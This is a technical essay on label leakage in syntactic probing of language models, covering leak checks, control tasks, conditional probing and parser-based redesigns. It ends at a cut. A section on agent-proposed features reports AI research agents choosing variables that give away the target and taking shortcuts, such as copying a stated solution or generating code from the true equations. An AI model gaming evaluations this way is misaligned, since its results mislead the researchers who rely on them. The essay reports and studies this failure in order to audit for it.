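Classifiers given the whole path label, the *case* feature or the distance all have the same held-out accuracy, though only the path label contains the answer. The path-label classifier gets "door" and "bank" wrong because their paths include *xcomp*, the label for a type of subordinate clause, which never occurs in the training sentences. A classifier given only the last part of the path label gets every noun right. A feature with many values can therefore leak the target label even when a classifier trained on it has low accuracy.

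The separation rate is high for the path label, as it should be, but it is misleading for other features. The *case* feature scores 0% because of one noun, "day", which is *obl* without a preposition. Without that noun, the rate is 36%, so a single exception or annotation error can hide a fairly strong rule. The spelling of the noun scores 100% only because no noun occurs twice. Unique values also inflate NMI, which is higher for the spelling than for *case* or distance. The spelling still has an NMI of 0.61 after the labels are shuffled, so none of that figure reflects a real connection. It is sensible to report the shuffled NMI next to the real one, and to calculate the separation rate only for values that occur several times.

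Features can also predict the label better together than separately, so the audit needs a feature-only baseline, a classifier that receives all the proposed features and no hidden states. Suppose the path label has already been dropped. A decision tree could predict *obj* if the noun has no *case* dependent, *obl* if it has one and its head is at least five words away, and *nmod* otherwise. This tree gets five of the six test nouns right (83%), compared with 67% for either feature alone. Distance helps because an object often stands between a verb and its oblique phrase.

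### What the results allow a researcher to do

The path label has to go, whatever its accuracy, because a rule recovers the target from it.

The *case* feature leaves about 0.88 of the label's 1.58 bits unresolved, so the model's hidden states could still add information. A researcher may keep the feature and report the feature-only baseline next to the probe's score. If the baseline gets 83% and the probe gets 85%, the model may account for the two-point difference, but no more. Replacing the hidden states with noise, one of the controls in the next section, helps show whether it does.

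Knowing the distance leaves about 0.90 bits of uncertainty about the label, and the two are related through English word order rather than a UD rule. Distance can stay as a feature under the same conditions, but then, as with edge probing, the result can't show that the model finds heads.

A baseline near chance does not rule out leakage, because a different type of classifier might still get the label from the features. For instance, whether two words share a head follows exactly from the positions of their heads, but a linear classifier that treats each position as a separate category can't compare the two positions. It is safer to run both a linear classifier and a more flexible one, such as boosted decision trees.

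Twelve nouns are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real audit needs thousands of rows, because with so few nouns each test noun changes the score by 17 percentage points. All words from a sentence should be on the same side of the train/test split, since their path labels overlap.

### Why a high score is only a reason to inspect

A feature can predict the label very well without leakage. For example, a word's spelling predicts its relation label well, but the spelling comes from the text, not from the parse.

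The checks measure association, but a leak differs from a good predictor in how the association came about. Galal accepts that a legitimate feature may occur with only one label if the classes are that easy to separate, so he also looked for a specific mechanism.

He studied Edge-IIoTset, a dataset for detecting attacks on industrial devices, on which published classifiers score above 99%. The dataset's preparation instructions are to treat seven text columns as categories. In a subset of 157,800 rows, four of those columns each had a separation rate of 100%, and a decision tree given any one of them had perfect held-out accuracy. The columns record properties of network messages and use zero for a missing value. Separate program runs had processed the normal traffic and the attacks, and they wrote the zero as "0" in normal rows and "0.0" in attack rows. The way a missing value is written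 has no meaning on a network, so this difference could only be an artefact.

Galal then trained six standard classifiers on the data, following the instructions. Five had perfect accuracy in all fifteen test splits, and the sixth had 99.998%. One of the five was naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. He included it because it should struggle with a realistic version of the task. After he corrected the data, naive Bayes's macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, fell to 0.70, while the best classifier still reached 0.95. The correction also removed duplicates and recoded some long text fields, so the spelling of zero may not account for the whole drop, but duplicates made up only 0.5% of the rows. When he rebuilt the dataset from the raw recordings and processed every file the same way, no column had a separation rate above 3%.

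His figures also show why no single check is enough. Three other columns had the same fault in reverse, with "0" only in attack rows, and had separation rates of 19% to 40%. Their single-column accuracy was 84.6%, exactly what a classifier that always answers "attack" would score, so accuracy alone would not have exposed them. On a larger subset of over two million rows, three of the four fully revealing columns had an NMI of only 0.89 because they had more distinct values than there were classes, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have missed them.

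The fault had gone unreported for about four years, likely in part because a popular data-analysis library reads "0" and "0.0" as the same number by default, which hides the difference. Reading every column as text reveals it.

Parse features can also leak the label through the way a script writes missing values. The root of a sentence has no head, so its distance to the head is undefined. If the script writes −1 for that distance, −1 always identifies the label *root*, even if distance is a poor predictor of the other relations. An audit should therefore list how each script writes missing values and run the checks separately on the rows that contain them.

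### When the answer is available but the model may not use it

Finding the label in the input doesn't show how much a particular model relies on it. Two studies of legal data tested this reliance by removing the material that revealed the label and measuring the change.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, examined tasks built from the decisions of courts in five European countries. The labels, such as the type of court or the form of the decision, came from the courts' own records, and many decisions print the same information near the top. He wrote a scan that uses no model and searches the first 1,500 characters for the name of a possible label, returning the most common label if it finds none. The scan reached 96% on the form of Dutch decisions and 84% on the type of French court, compared with 50% and 33% for always choosing the most common label.

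He then replaced the label names with a mask and tested nine language models on the same documents. In all six affected tasks, the scan's accuracy fell to or below that of always guessing the most common label. The models' accuracy dropped significantly in 39 of the 54 model-task pairs. On the Dutch task, one model fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while another, Claude Sonnet 5, lost only 0.1 points. On the French task, which the scan had largely solved, the median model lost 1.1 points.

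The scan was also misleading in the opposite direction. It scored 66% on the form of Polish decisions, and the models did only slightly better, which suggested that they too were relying on the label name. With the names masked, the scan fell to 33%, but the models still scored between 57% and 71%. They may have been using other cues that the mask left in place, such as case-number prefixes. Accuracy after masking is therefore an upper limit on what a model does beyond finding the label name.

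A parse audit can use the scan directly, searching each feature value for the name of its target label. This catches path labels such as obl+case, which contains the label "case". It won't catch a depth computed from the head's depth, or a path label replaced with a number.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) asked separately whether leaked features are enough to predict the outcome and whether a classifier needs them. They collected 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims and trained classifiers to predict whether a claim succeeded, failed, or ended in some other way. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both traceable to the written judgment. The outcome came from the same judgment, so a graph of sources would have shown that the features and labels shared a source.

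Their best interpretable classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of these as likely to give away the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". Watson and colleagues compared four conditions:

| Condition | Macro-F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged ones removed at test time | 60.85 |
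| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

The classifier that received only flagged phrases scored within about six points of the full one, and above the roughly 51 that legal experts achieved from the same descriptions and summaries. This alone doesn't show that leakage explains most of the result, because retraining without those phrases lowered the score by less than a point, so the remaining phrases carried much of the same information. Removing the flagged phrases only at test time lowered the score by about a point and a half, which measures how much a classifier that has already learned to use them depends on them.

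The small loss after retraining doesn't show that the remaining phrases were free of leakage. A law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked 30 of the language model's decisions. The professor agreed with 53% and the candidate with 67%, so some revealing phrases probably went unflagged, and some flagged ones may have been harmless. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicts success, but it is also part of the name of a type of claim.

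All three comparisons carry over to a probe with parse features. Training on the proposed features alone gives the feature-only baseline. If a path label is among the features, removing it at test time will probably make performance collapse, because the path label was enough to predict the target during training. The collapse proves that the probe relied on the path label but doesn't show what the hidden states contain. Retraining without the path label comes closer to showing that, provided the researcher has found every other feature that gives the target label away. Finding these features is easier with parse features than with legal phrases, because the researcher can check the annotation columns each feature uses instead of judging whether a phrase sounds suspicious.

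### Features proposed by language-model agents

Agents like those in *SAEScientist-Bench* need the same audit when they propose features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar system that ranks its explanations on seven metrics, such as how well an explanation separates texts that should activate a feature from texts that should not. None of these metrics measures where an explanation's information came from. This omission is reasonable when the agent tests explanations on newly written texts, but a path label would score well on the same metrics if one parser supplied both the feature and the labels.

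An agent that searches for the best-scoring feature is likely to find a leaked one, since nothing scores higher. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that chose variables for predicting death in hospital. Some variables, such as the length of the stay, are unknown when the patient is admitted. In September 2026 runs without an explicit restriction, two hosted models, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra, each selected such variables 10 out of 10 times. A simple algorithm that adds whichever variable improves the score most did the same, so the behaviour doesn't require an intention to cheat.

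Telling the agents to use only what is known at admission helped, but not consistently. With that instruction, neither model selected a leaking variable in its 10 runs. In runs from the previous month, with the same kind of instruction, DeepSeek-chat selected leaking variables in 9 out of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 out of 10, although Bao and colleagues no longer have full logs of those runs. Checking the source of each variable worked better than filtering for suspicious names, because renaming a variable defeated only the filter. The source check also rejects any constructed variable whose sources the agent hasn't declared, which is a good rule for parse features too. Clinical experts have yet to validate the rules that decide which variables leak.

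The problem extends beyond choosing variables. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of language model and software on 100 research tasks. An automated judge found circular validation or reliance on shortcuts in 69% of the 800 runs, though that category is much broader than label leakage. In one run, the agent had to learn the solution of an equation from training examples, but the task's documentation stated the exact solution. The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data and got an error close to zero. In another run, the agent had to learn how a system changes over time from noisy observations, but its code contained the equations that had generated the data.

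Agents do not always exploit such openings. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found that neither of the two automated research systems they tested looked at test data during training. But they also found that a finished paper is a poor basis for an audit, since a language model checking for methodological faults was right 51% of the time with only the paper and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. An agent that proposes a parse feature should therefore provide the script that computes it, so that a researcher can trace the columns it uses and repeat the dummy-label test.

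## Controls that measure what the model adds

When a probe receives both parse features and hidden states, its score may come from either. To measure the hidden states' contribution, a researcher changes one part of the experiment (the hidden states, the features or the labels), retrains the probe and compares the scores. The controls differ in what they detect, and the best-known one, selectivity, gives a better result when the label has leaked.

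### Replacing the hidden states

The simplest control keeps the parse features and puts something less informative in place of the hidden states. There are several options:

| Replacement | What it preserves | Meaning of an unchanged score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The number and scale of the values | The probe didn't need the hidden states |
| Hidden states shuffled among all words | Real vectors, attached to the wrong words | The same, without unfamiliar input |
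| Hidden states shuffled among occurrences of one word | The word's identity | The probe didn't need the context |
| Hidden states from an untrained model | The word's identity and traces of nearby words | The probe didn't need the model's training |

If a path label has leaked the answer, the score stays near 100% with all four. An unchanged score is a warning of leakage, but it may also occur because the hidden states contain nothing about the label or only repeat what the features already provide. Running the probe on the hidden states alone distinguishes these cases.

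Adding a few hundred random columns to the features can also lower the score, because the probe may overfit the noise when the training set is small. The probe with real hidden states should therefore beat both features alone and features plus noise before we credit the model with any improvement.

Replacing a model's vectors with random ones sometimes shows that much of the result comes from the method. Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, re-examined a technique that builds a tree from how strongly hiding one word changes BERT's vector for another. The trees are constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases instead of linking them in pairs. On short sentences, the technique scored an F1 of 58.0 with BERT's vectors and 51.6 with random ones. A tree that always branches to the right scored 56.7. Most of the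 58.0 therefore came from the shape of tree that the algorithm tends to build.

Replacing the trained model with an untrained one is the most demanding control, and researchers have often found that the untrained model does nearly as well. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of this to repetition in the data. They compared BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, with versions that had random weights, on 17 edge-probing datasets. In the English Web Treebank, 38% of the test pairs for relation labelling also occurred in the training data, always with the same label. For parts of speech, the share was 90%. A probe can memorise these repeated items from almost any vectors that identify the words.

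Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items from the test set. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on BERT. The scores for all items are calculated from the percentage drops they published.

| Task | Items | Trained | Untrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 94.4 | 63.5 | 30.9 |
| | Not repeated | 79.7 | 25.9 | 53.8 |
| Relation label | All | 76.0 | 46.1 | 29.9 |
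| | Not repeated | 69.4 | 32.6 | 36.8 |

Filtering of this kind is worth doing in any probing experiment, but it doesn't remove label leakage.

Their results also include a case in which the control fails for another reason. The task was to decide whether two words are linked at all, using the Penn Treebank, an older corpus of hand-parsed English. After filtering, a linear probe was right 64.5% of the time with trained BERT and 63.1% with untrained BERT. A network with one hidden layer got 86.7% and 80.1%. The probes received the average of the two words' vectors, so the linear probe could only add up a separate score for each word and couldn't test whether the two words fit together. A small gap between trained and untrained models may therefore reflect a probe that is too weak for the task.

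### Removing or scrambling the parse features

The researcher can instead keep the hidden states and remove the parse features, either by retraining without them or by scrambling them only at test time.

Niu and colleagues used both methods in their RH Probe, which seems to be the closest published case to the leaky design. The probe's task is to write out a sentence's constituency tree as a string of brackets and labels. Its input can include word vectors, part-of-speech tags, and a number called the Roark–Hollingshead distance, or RH distance, for each pair of neighbouring words. If *h* is the height of the smallest phrase that contains both words, and *H* is the height of the whole tree, the distance is:

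*d* = (*h* − 2) / (*H* − 1)

In their example, "my dog is cute", the tree has height 5. "My" and "dog" meet in a noun phrase of height 3, so their distance is 1/4. "Dog" and "is" meet at the top, so their distance is 3/4. "Is" and "cute" meet in a verb phrase of height 4, so their distance is 2/4.

Niu and colleagues don't state which trees they used to compute the distances. But in their example, they compute them from the same tree that the probe should produce, and the only trees they name for the experiment are the Penn Treebank's gold trees. Feature and target therefore almost certainly share a parse. This is closer to the leaky design than the graph network that Dai and colleagues trained, because the probe receives parse features alongside a language model's vectors. Niu and colleagues included the distances deliberately, as a rival source of information to compare with BERT.

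They also proved that the distances determine the shape of any binary tree, one in which every phrase has two parts. A perfect reader of the distances would therefore get every unlabelled tree right. The actual probe, a recurrent network that writes the tree one symbol at a time, managed far less:

| Probe input | Well-formed trees | Exact, ignoring labels | Exact, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
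| BERT | 12.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| RH distances | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| BERT, distances | 17.7% | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| Distances, tags | 16.5% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| BERT, distances, tags | 18.1% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

With the distances alone, the probe got only 7.7% of the unlabelled trees exactly right. A leaked feature produces a near-perfect score only if the probe can learn the rule that recovers the answer. The probe can do this for a path label by reading the last part, but for RH distances it has to rebuild a tree from a list of fractions. The network usually failed even to produce balanced brackets.

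Removing the distances from the third row lowers unlabelled accuracy by 5.8 points, while removing BERT lowers it by half a point. Niu and colleagues conclude that removing word vectors lowers performance, and therefore that BERT contains useful syntactic information. But the last two rows show that without BERT, the probe produces slightly fewer well-formed trees and gets more trees exactly right, both with and without labels. Vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also did better than BERT in the full combination, with 6.4% of labelled trees exactly right. These results are therefore weak evidence that BERT adds information about sentence structure beyond the other inputs, especially as all the scores are so low.

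Niu and colleagues got a different ranking when they trained the probe on BERT vectors, distances and tags, then replaced one input with noise at test time. Unlabelled accuracy fell from 6.8% to 2.6% when the distances were replaced, and to 0.5% when the BERT vectors were. The trained probe relied more on BERT than on the distances, even though a probe retrained without BERT did slightly better. Part of the drop may come from the amount of noise, since BERT contributes hundreds of values per word and the distances very few. Shuffling real vectors among words would be a fairer test, because it keeps the input within the range the probe saw in training.

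Removing the features shows how well the hidden states predict the label by themselves. It leaves open whether they add anything to the features.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, designed a comparison for that purpose. Let *z* be the proposed features, *h* the hidden state, and Perf a probe's score on held-out data. The usual way to compare the hidden state with a baseline is to train a probe on each and subtract:

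Perf(*h*) − Perf(*z*)

Conditional probing gives the features to both probes:

Perf([*z*; *h*]) − Perf([*z*; 0])

The square brackets mean the two vectors are joined into one. The 0 is a vector of zeros as long as *h*, which keeps the inputs the same size, though a probe trained on *z* alone would work equally well. The difference is the conditional gain.

Hewitt illustrates the two formulas with a sentence that uses "record" both as a noun and as a verb. A probe that sees each word without its context gets 75% of the parts of speech right. He then imagines a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it isn't the usual one for that word. A probe given only this representation gets 25%, so subtracting the context-free score gives −50 points, which makes the representation look worthless. A probe given both the representation and the context-free input corrects the remaining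 errors and gains 25 points.

The published experiments used a model's embedding layer, which ignores context, as the baseline, and measured usable information in bits. On ELMo, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditioning on the baseline gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word alone already provides. In RoBERTa, conditioning also showed that context-dependent part-of-speech information lasted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested. For relation labels, ELMo's first layer had 0.18 bits more than the second by subtraction and 0.13 bits more by conditioning.

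To measure the gain in bits, Hewitt and colleagues use the probe's average log loss as its score. Write *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*Z*) for the lowest loss that any probe in a chosen family V, such as the linear ones, can reach with the features alone. The gain then estimates:

*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*Z*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*|*Z*, *h*)

The theory requires the family of probes to include some that ignore part of their input, so in principle extra input never reduces performance. If an experiment produces a negative gain, the likely cause is overfitting or poor training.

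A researcher can measure what a model gains from context, beyond the parse features and the word itself, by including both the features and the word's embedding in the baseline *z*.

When the label has leaked and the probe can read it from the features, no uncertainty about the label is left to reduce, so the conditional gain is 0 whatever the model encodes. A gain of 0 is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the property. Encoding probes, which predict hidden states from features instead of the reverse, don't have this particular limit.

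The opposite error can occur when the features are hard for the probe to decode, because a weak feature-only baseline inflates the gain from adding the model. Adding BERT to the RH distances raised unlabelled accuracy from 7.7% to 8.2%. The distances already determine the tree, so BERT cannot have added information about its shape, and any real improvement must come from making the answer easier to find.

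A positive gain also doesn't mean that the hidden states encode the whole label. Suppose the feature records whether a noun has a *case* dependent, and the model encodes only whether the noun's head is a verb or another noun. Neither is enough to identify obliques, since *nmod* nouns also have *case* dependents and direct objects also depend on verbs, but together they identify most obliques. The gain would be large even though the model contributed only the type of head.

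### Control tasks and selectivity

Another kind of control changes the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's accuracy came from the model or from the probe's ability to memorise words. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For parts of speech, "on" might be labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence. The probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

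For the task of finding a word's head, Hewitt and Liang gave each word one of three random rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, with default settings:

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
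| Head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are almost equally accurate, but the network is much better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity is still a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

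That inference fails when the label has leaked. The random label of "on" depends on the word, not on its place in the tree, so the path label obl+case contains the real label, *case*, but barely helps predict the random one. The leak therefore raises accuracy on the real task but barely changes it on the control task, which increases selectivity and makes the faulty experiment look better than a sound one.

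Even without leakage, selectivity doesn't measure what a model's processing adds. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, probed the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a very long list of numbers, most of them zero. They used hidden states from a late layer of Llama 3 8B. The probe's accuracy was 0.88 on real parts of speech and 0.54 on random ones, a selectivity of 0.34. A probe on the model's embedding layer also reached 0.88. The selectivity is good evidence against pure memorisation, but the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the autoencoder's values contain more information about parts of speech than the word embeddings do before the model processes context.

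Researchers have also questioned whether the control task is a fair comparison. Pimentel and colleagues object that the task would make "love" either a noun or a verb, never both, so it doesn't resemble language. The best possible solution to it is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that probes a model with prompts. It scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe compared, although the paper's other evidence had ranked the method best. *Probing via Prompting* questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe, because hidden states that identify words clearly also make the random labels easier to learn.

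### Control labels based on the parse

A control task can detect leakage if its random labels depend on the suspect feature instead of the word. The following version is constructed, not an established method. Assign each complete path label a random relation label, and keep it wherever that path occurs. Every word with the path obl+case might become *amod*, for example, and every word with the path obj+det might become *nsubj*. A probe that receives path labels can look up these answers as easily as the real ones. Invented scores show the pattern to expect:

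| Probe input | Real labels | Random by word | Random by path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Path labels | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

When the control assigns random labels by word, the probe that receives only path labels has the highest selectivity, 0.64, although it doesn't use a language model. It gets 0.35 on the control because some paths narrow down the word. For example, a path that ends in *det* usually leads to "the" or "a". When the control assigns random labels by path, selectivity drops to 0 for both probes that receive path labels, but it is 0.38 for the probe that receives only hidden states.

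This control works only if the feature has more values than the target. If the researcher has reduced the path label to its last part, random labels just rename or merge the relations, and an ordinary probe on hidden states will predict them about as well as the real relations. The comparison should also leave out test words whose path label never occurred in training, since no probe could have learned their random labels.

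Another constructed control shuffles the real labels among words that share a feature value. If the feature is a path label, those words all have the same relation, so the shuffle changes nothing and the leak is obvious before any training. If the feature is the presence of a *case* dependent, the shuffle preserves the connection between feature and label but breaks the connection between a word's label and its hidden state. After retraining, the score should fall to that of the features alone. The amount by which the original score exceeds the shuffled scores is what the hidden states add, and repeating the shuffle shows how much of it could be chance. Unlike random labels by path, this control works even when the feature has no more values than the target.

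Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, ranked attention heads by how well each picks out relations such as subject and object. They worried that some heads only respond to words that often occur together, so they added two controls. One replaces a word with a related form that makes the sentence ungrammatical, such as "introduction" for "introduced". The other keeps the sentence but pairs a head word with a random, unrelated word and labels the pair as if it had the relation. They then lowered the rank of heads that did well on these false examples. For real relations between words that rarely occur together, the new top heads were more accurate than the old ones, by 9.2 points in BERT and 4.1 in RoBERTa.

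These controls address word association and would give mixed results with a leaked feature. Word substitution could expose the leak if the researcher keeps the features from the original parse, because the probe would still predict the subject of the replaced verb, whatever the new hidden states contain. If the researcher parses the altered sentence again, the feature changes too, and the test would no longer expose the leak. False pairs are a worse control for this purpose. A feature that gives the path between two words shows that a false pair is not linked, so a leaky probe would reject nearly all false pairs and appear unusually resistant to spurious associations.

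### The size and uncertainty of a baseline

All these controls subtract a baseline, and the result can depend on details of that baseline that have nothing to do with the model. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studies this issue in a different problem, detecting whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. Braun trains a probe to distinguish suspect questions from comparable new ones. Because the two sets may also differ in wording, Braun declares nuisance features in advance, such as text length and short letter sequences, and subtracts the accuracy of a probe that uses only those features.

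He tested the plain difference on simulated data with no contamination, where a sound test would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The plain difference raised one 3% of the time with 96 nuisance columns, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. The larger sets contained at least as much information, but the probe had to estimate more weights from the same number of examples. Its baseline accuracy therefore fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which made the model's hidden states look better by comparison.

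The number of parse features can distort the conditional gain in either direction. If each path label has its own column, there may be thousands of columns, and the gain will look too large if the baseline is undertrained. If there are only two or three features, most of the columns come from the hidden states, and the extra overfitting makes the gain look too small. The zeros in conditional probing don't correct for this because the probe can't overfit to them. It can overfit to noise of the same size as the hidden states, which is a reason to report features plus noise as well as features alone.

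Braun avoids the problem by comparing layers with weights that sum to zero, which cancels the nuisance baseline. The syntactic equivalent is to test whether features plus layer 7 do better than features plus layer 0. His method also estimates how wording alone affects each layer and subtracts that effect. On real models, this correction varied more across data splits than the test statistic did when he shuffled the labels. Accounting for that variation raised the *p*-value of his one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. A baseline score is also an estimate, so a researcher should repeat the split and report how much both scores vary.

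### Which score describes the model

The next table compares two constructed experiments that use the same model and target. The proposed feature in the first is a path label, and in the second it is a set of parse features that does not fully determine the target label.

| Probe input | Full leakage | Partial leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states alone | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Features alone | 0.99 | 0.80 |
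| Features and hidden states | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Features and noise | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Conditional gain | 0.00 | 0.13 |

With full leakage, only the 0.88 score, from the probe that never received the path label, is evidence about the model. The 0.99 score comes from the parse, as the noise run confirms. Neither the gain of 0 nor the 11-point gap between hidden states and features is evidence against the model, because the features were certain to score higher.

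With partial leakage, the researcher may report both 0.88 and the gain of 0.13 if the report names the features, as in "adding layer 7 to these features raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.93". Adding the hidden states removed 65% of the errors made with the features alone. The researcher should not report the combined score of 0.93 alone, because readers would also credit the model with the 0.80 that the features achieved without it.

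The gain of 0.13 also measures only part of what the model encodes. The hidden states alone are right for 88% of words and the features alone for 80%, so both are right for at least 68%. This overlap counts toward the hidden states' score of 0.88 but not toward the gain.

Whether 0.13 is more than chance depends on how many predictions changed. With 1,000 test words, the hidden states might correct 150 errors and introduce 20 new ones, for a net gain of 130 correct predictions. The standard error of that gain would be about 12 if the words were independent, but words from the same sentence are not, so resampling whole sentences gives a better estimate.

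To find how much of the 0.88 and the 0.13 comes from training, the researcher needs to repeat both runs with an untrained model. If the untrained model's hidden states score 0.70 alone, and adding them to the features raises the score from 0.80 to 0.85, training accounts for 0.18 of the 0.88 and 0.08 of the 0.13.

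## Redesigning the experiment so that features and labels are independent

A parse feature can depend on the target label because both contain the same parsing mistakes, or because the label follows from the feature by definition, as a relation label follows from a path label. Changing the source of the annotation helps only with the shared mistakes. To remove dependence by definition, a researcher has to change the features or choose test sentences in which the features can't help predict the label.

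| Change | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels, parser features | Mistakes common to feature and label | The relation label inside the path label |
| Two parsers | Some of those mistakes | The relation label inside the path label, and mistakes both parsers make |
| Features from the text alone | Any use of a parse | Ordinary associations between words and grammar |
| Features from the words so far | Information from later words | Leakage through the earlier words |
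| Test sentences with equal feature values | The feature's influence | Other differences between the sentences |
| Nonsense words | Clues from word meaning | Clues from word order, endings and function words |
| Held-out verbs | Memorised answers for particular verbs | Similarities between verbs |
| A stricter train/test split | Repeated sentences or trees | Every link between feature and label |

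### Gold labels with parser features

A common fix is to keep gold annotations for the labels and compute the features with an automatic parser. Parser errors then lower the feature's score, but parsers are now so accurate that the effect is small.

According to spaCy's published scores, the software library's transformer-based English parser finds the right head for 95.3% of words, and both the right head and the right relation for 93.9%. On similar text, a probe that reads the last part of this parser's path labels will match gold labels from the same scheme at least 93.9% of the time. If the target labels came from the same parse as the features, it would match them nearly 100% of the time. Switching to gold labels therefore lowers the score by at most about six points, and the probe can still score about 94% or higher without a language model.

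Less accurate parsers weaken the feature somewhat more. spaCy's *Get started* reports 95.1% accuracy on a development set for the transformer parser and 92.0% for a model that runs on an ordinary processor. In a 2021 competition on raw English text, the RobertNLP parser found the right head and relation for 88.5% of words, according to Universal Dependencies' *robertnlp primary1*. That test used a different scheme and also penalised mistakes in splitting the text into words and sentences, so these figures can't be used to rank the parsers. A path label that is right 88.5% of the time would still do slightly better than the relation probe that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained on multilingual BERT, which was right about 86% of the time.

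Using a parser with different label names doesn't help either. As Applied Language Technology's *Universal Dependencies*, part of an online course, explains, spaCy's English parser learned from a corpus that doesn't use the UD scheme. Its labels include *prep* for a preposition, *pobj* for the noun after it and *dobj* for a direct object. These are the resulting path labels for two constructed sentences:

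| Sentence | Word | spaCy path label | UD relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sat on the chair. | on | prep | *case* |
| | chair | prep+pobj | *obl* |
| He painted the roof of the barn. | of | dobj+prep | *case* |
| | barn | dobj+prep+pobj | *nmod* |

A probe can learn that a path ending in *prep* goes with *case*. It can also learn to distinguish *obl* from *nmod*, because the label before *prep* usually shows whether the phrase attaches to a verb or a noun.

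A parser trained on the treebank that supplies the gold labels will be more accurate on its training sentences than on new ones. If the probe trains on those sentences too, the parse feature will be more reliable during training than at test time. To avoid this, the researcher can divide the training sentences into ten parts and parse each part with a parser trained on the other nine.

### Two parsers

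For text without gold annotation, one parser can supply the features and another the labels. The earlier calculation gave 82% agreement for two parsers that were each right 90% of the time, but it assumed their errors were independent.

Accuracy scores don't show how many errors two parsers share. On the Czech test set of the 2021 competition, RobertNLP found the right head and relation for 92.2% of words, and a parser called COMBO did so for 93.3%, according to Universal Dependencies' *combo primary*. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.5% of words, but these scores are compatible with any figure from 0% to 6.7%. To measure the overlap, a researcher can run both parsers on gold-annotated sentences that neither saw in training and count the words on which they make the same mistake.

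Stanza and UDPipe 2 are common choices for UD parsing. Stanza's *Model Performance* reports on models trained on version 2.12 of the UD treebanks. *UDPipe 2 Models*, from ÚFAL, a research institute at Charles University in Prague, lists parsers also trained on gold UD data, using the treebanks' original training and test splits. For a given treebank, the two programs are therefore trained on largely the same sentences, and both can reproduce the same annotation mistakes.

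The parser may also be built on a language model that the experiment probes. For example, spaCy's transformer parser uses RoBERTa-base, so a researcher who probes RoBERTa on this parser's labels is using labels produced by an adapted copy of the same model. If RoBERTa represents a phrase misleadingly, the label and the probe's prediction could contain the same mistake, and the researcher would count the prediction as correct. This could favour RoBERTa over other models even when the probe receives no parse features. A parser unrelated to any of the probed models avoids this problem. Stanza's published scores are for parsers without transformers, though these use small character-level language models where possible.

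In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) tested how well probes generalise to new topics. No treebank had the topic labels they needed, so they took their probing labels from spaCy's small English parser, which they ran on 25,492 arguments about eight topics, such as gun control. For the dependency task, which works like edge probing, they selected up to 40,000 pairs of words with 41 relation labels.

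Waldis and colleagues report that the parser is 90–92% accurate, so perhaps one label in ten is wrong. They defend the labels partly by showing that BERT's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 86.3% as they increased the data to 320,000 pairs, which brought it closer to the 89–95% in earlier studies. This shows that a probe can learn the labels, but it can also learn a parser's regular mistakes, so correcting a few hundred labels by hand would be a more direct check.

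### Features from the text alone

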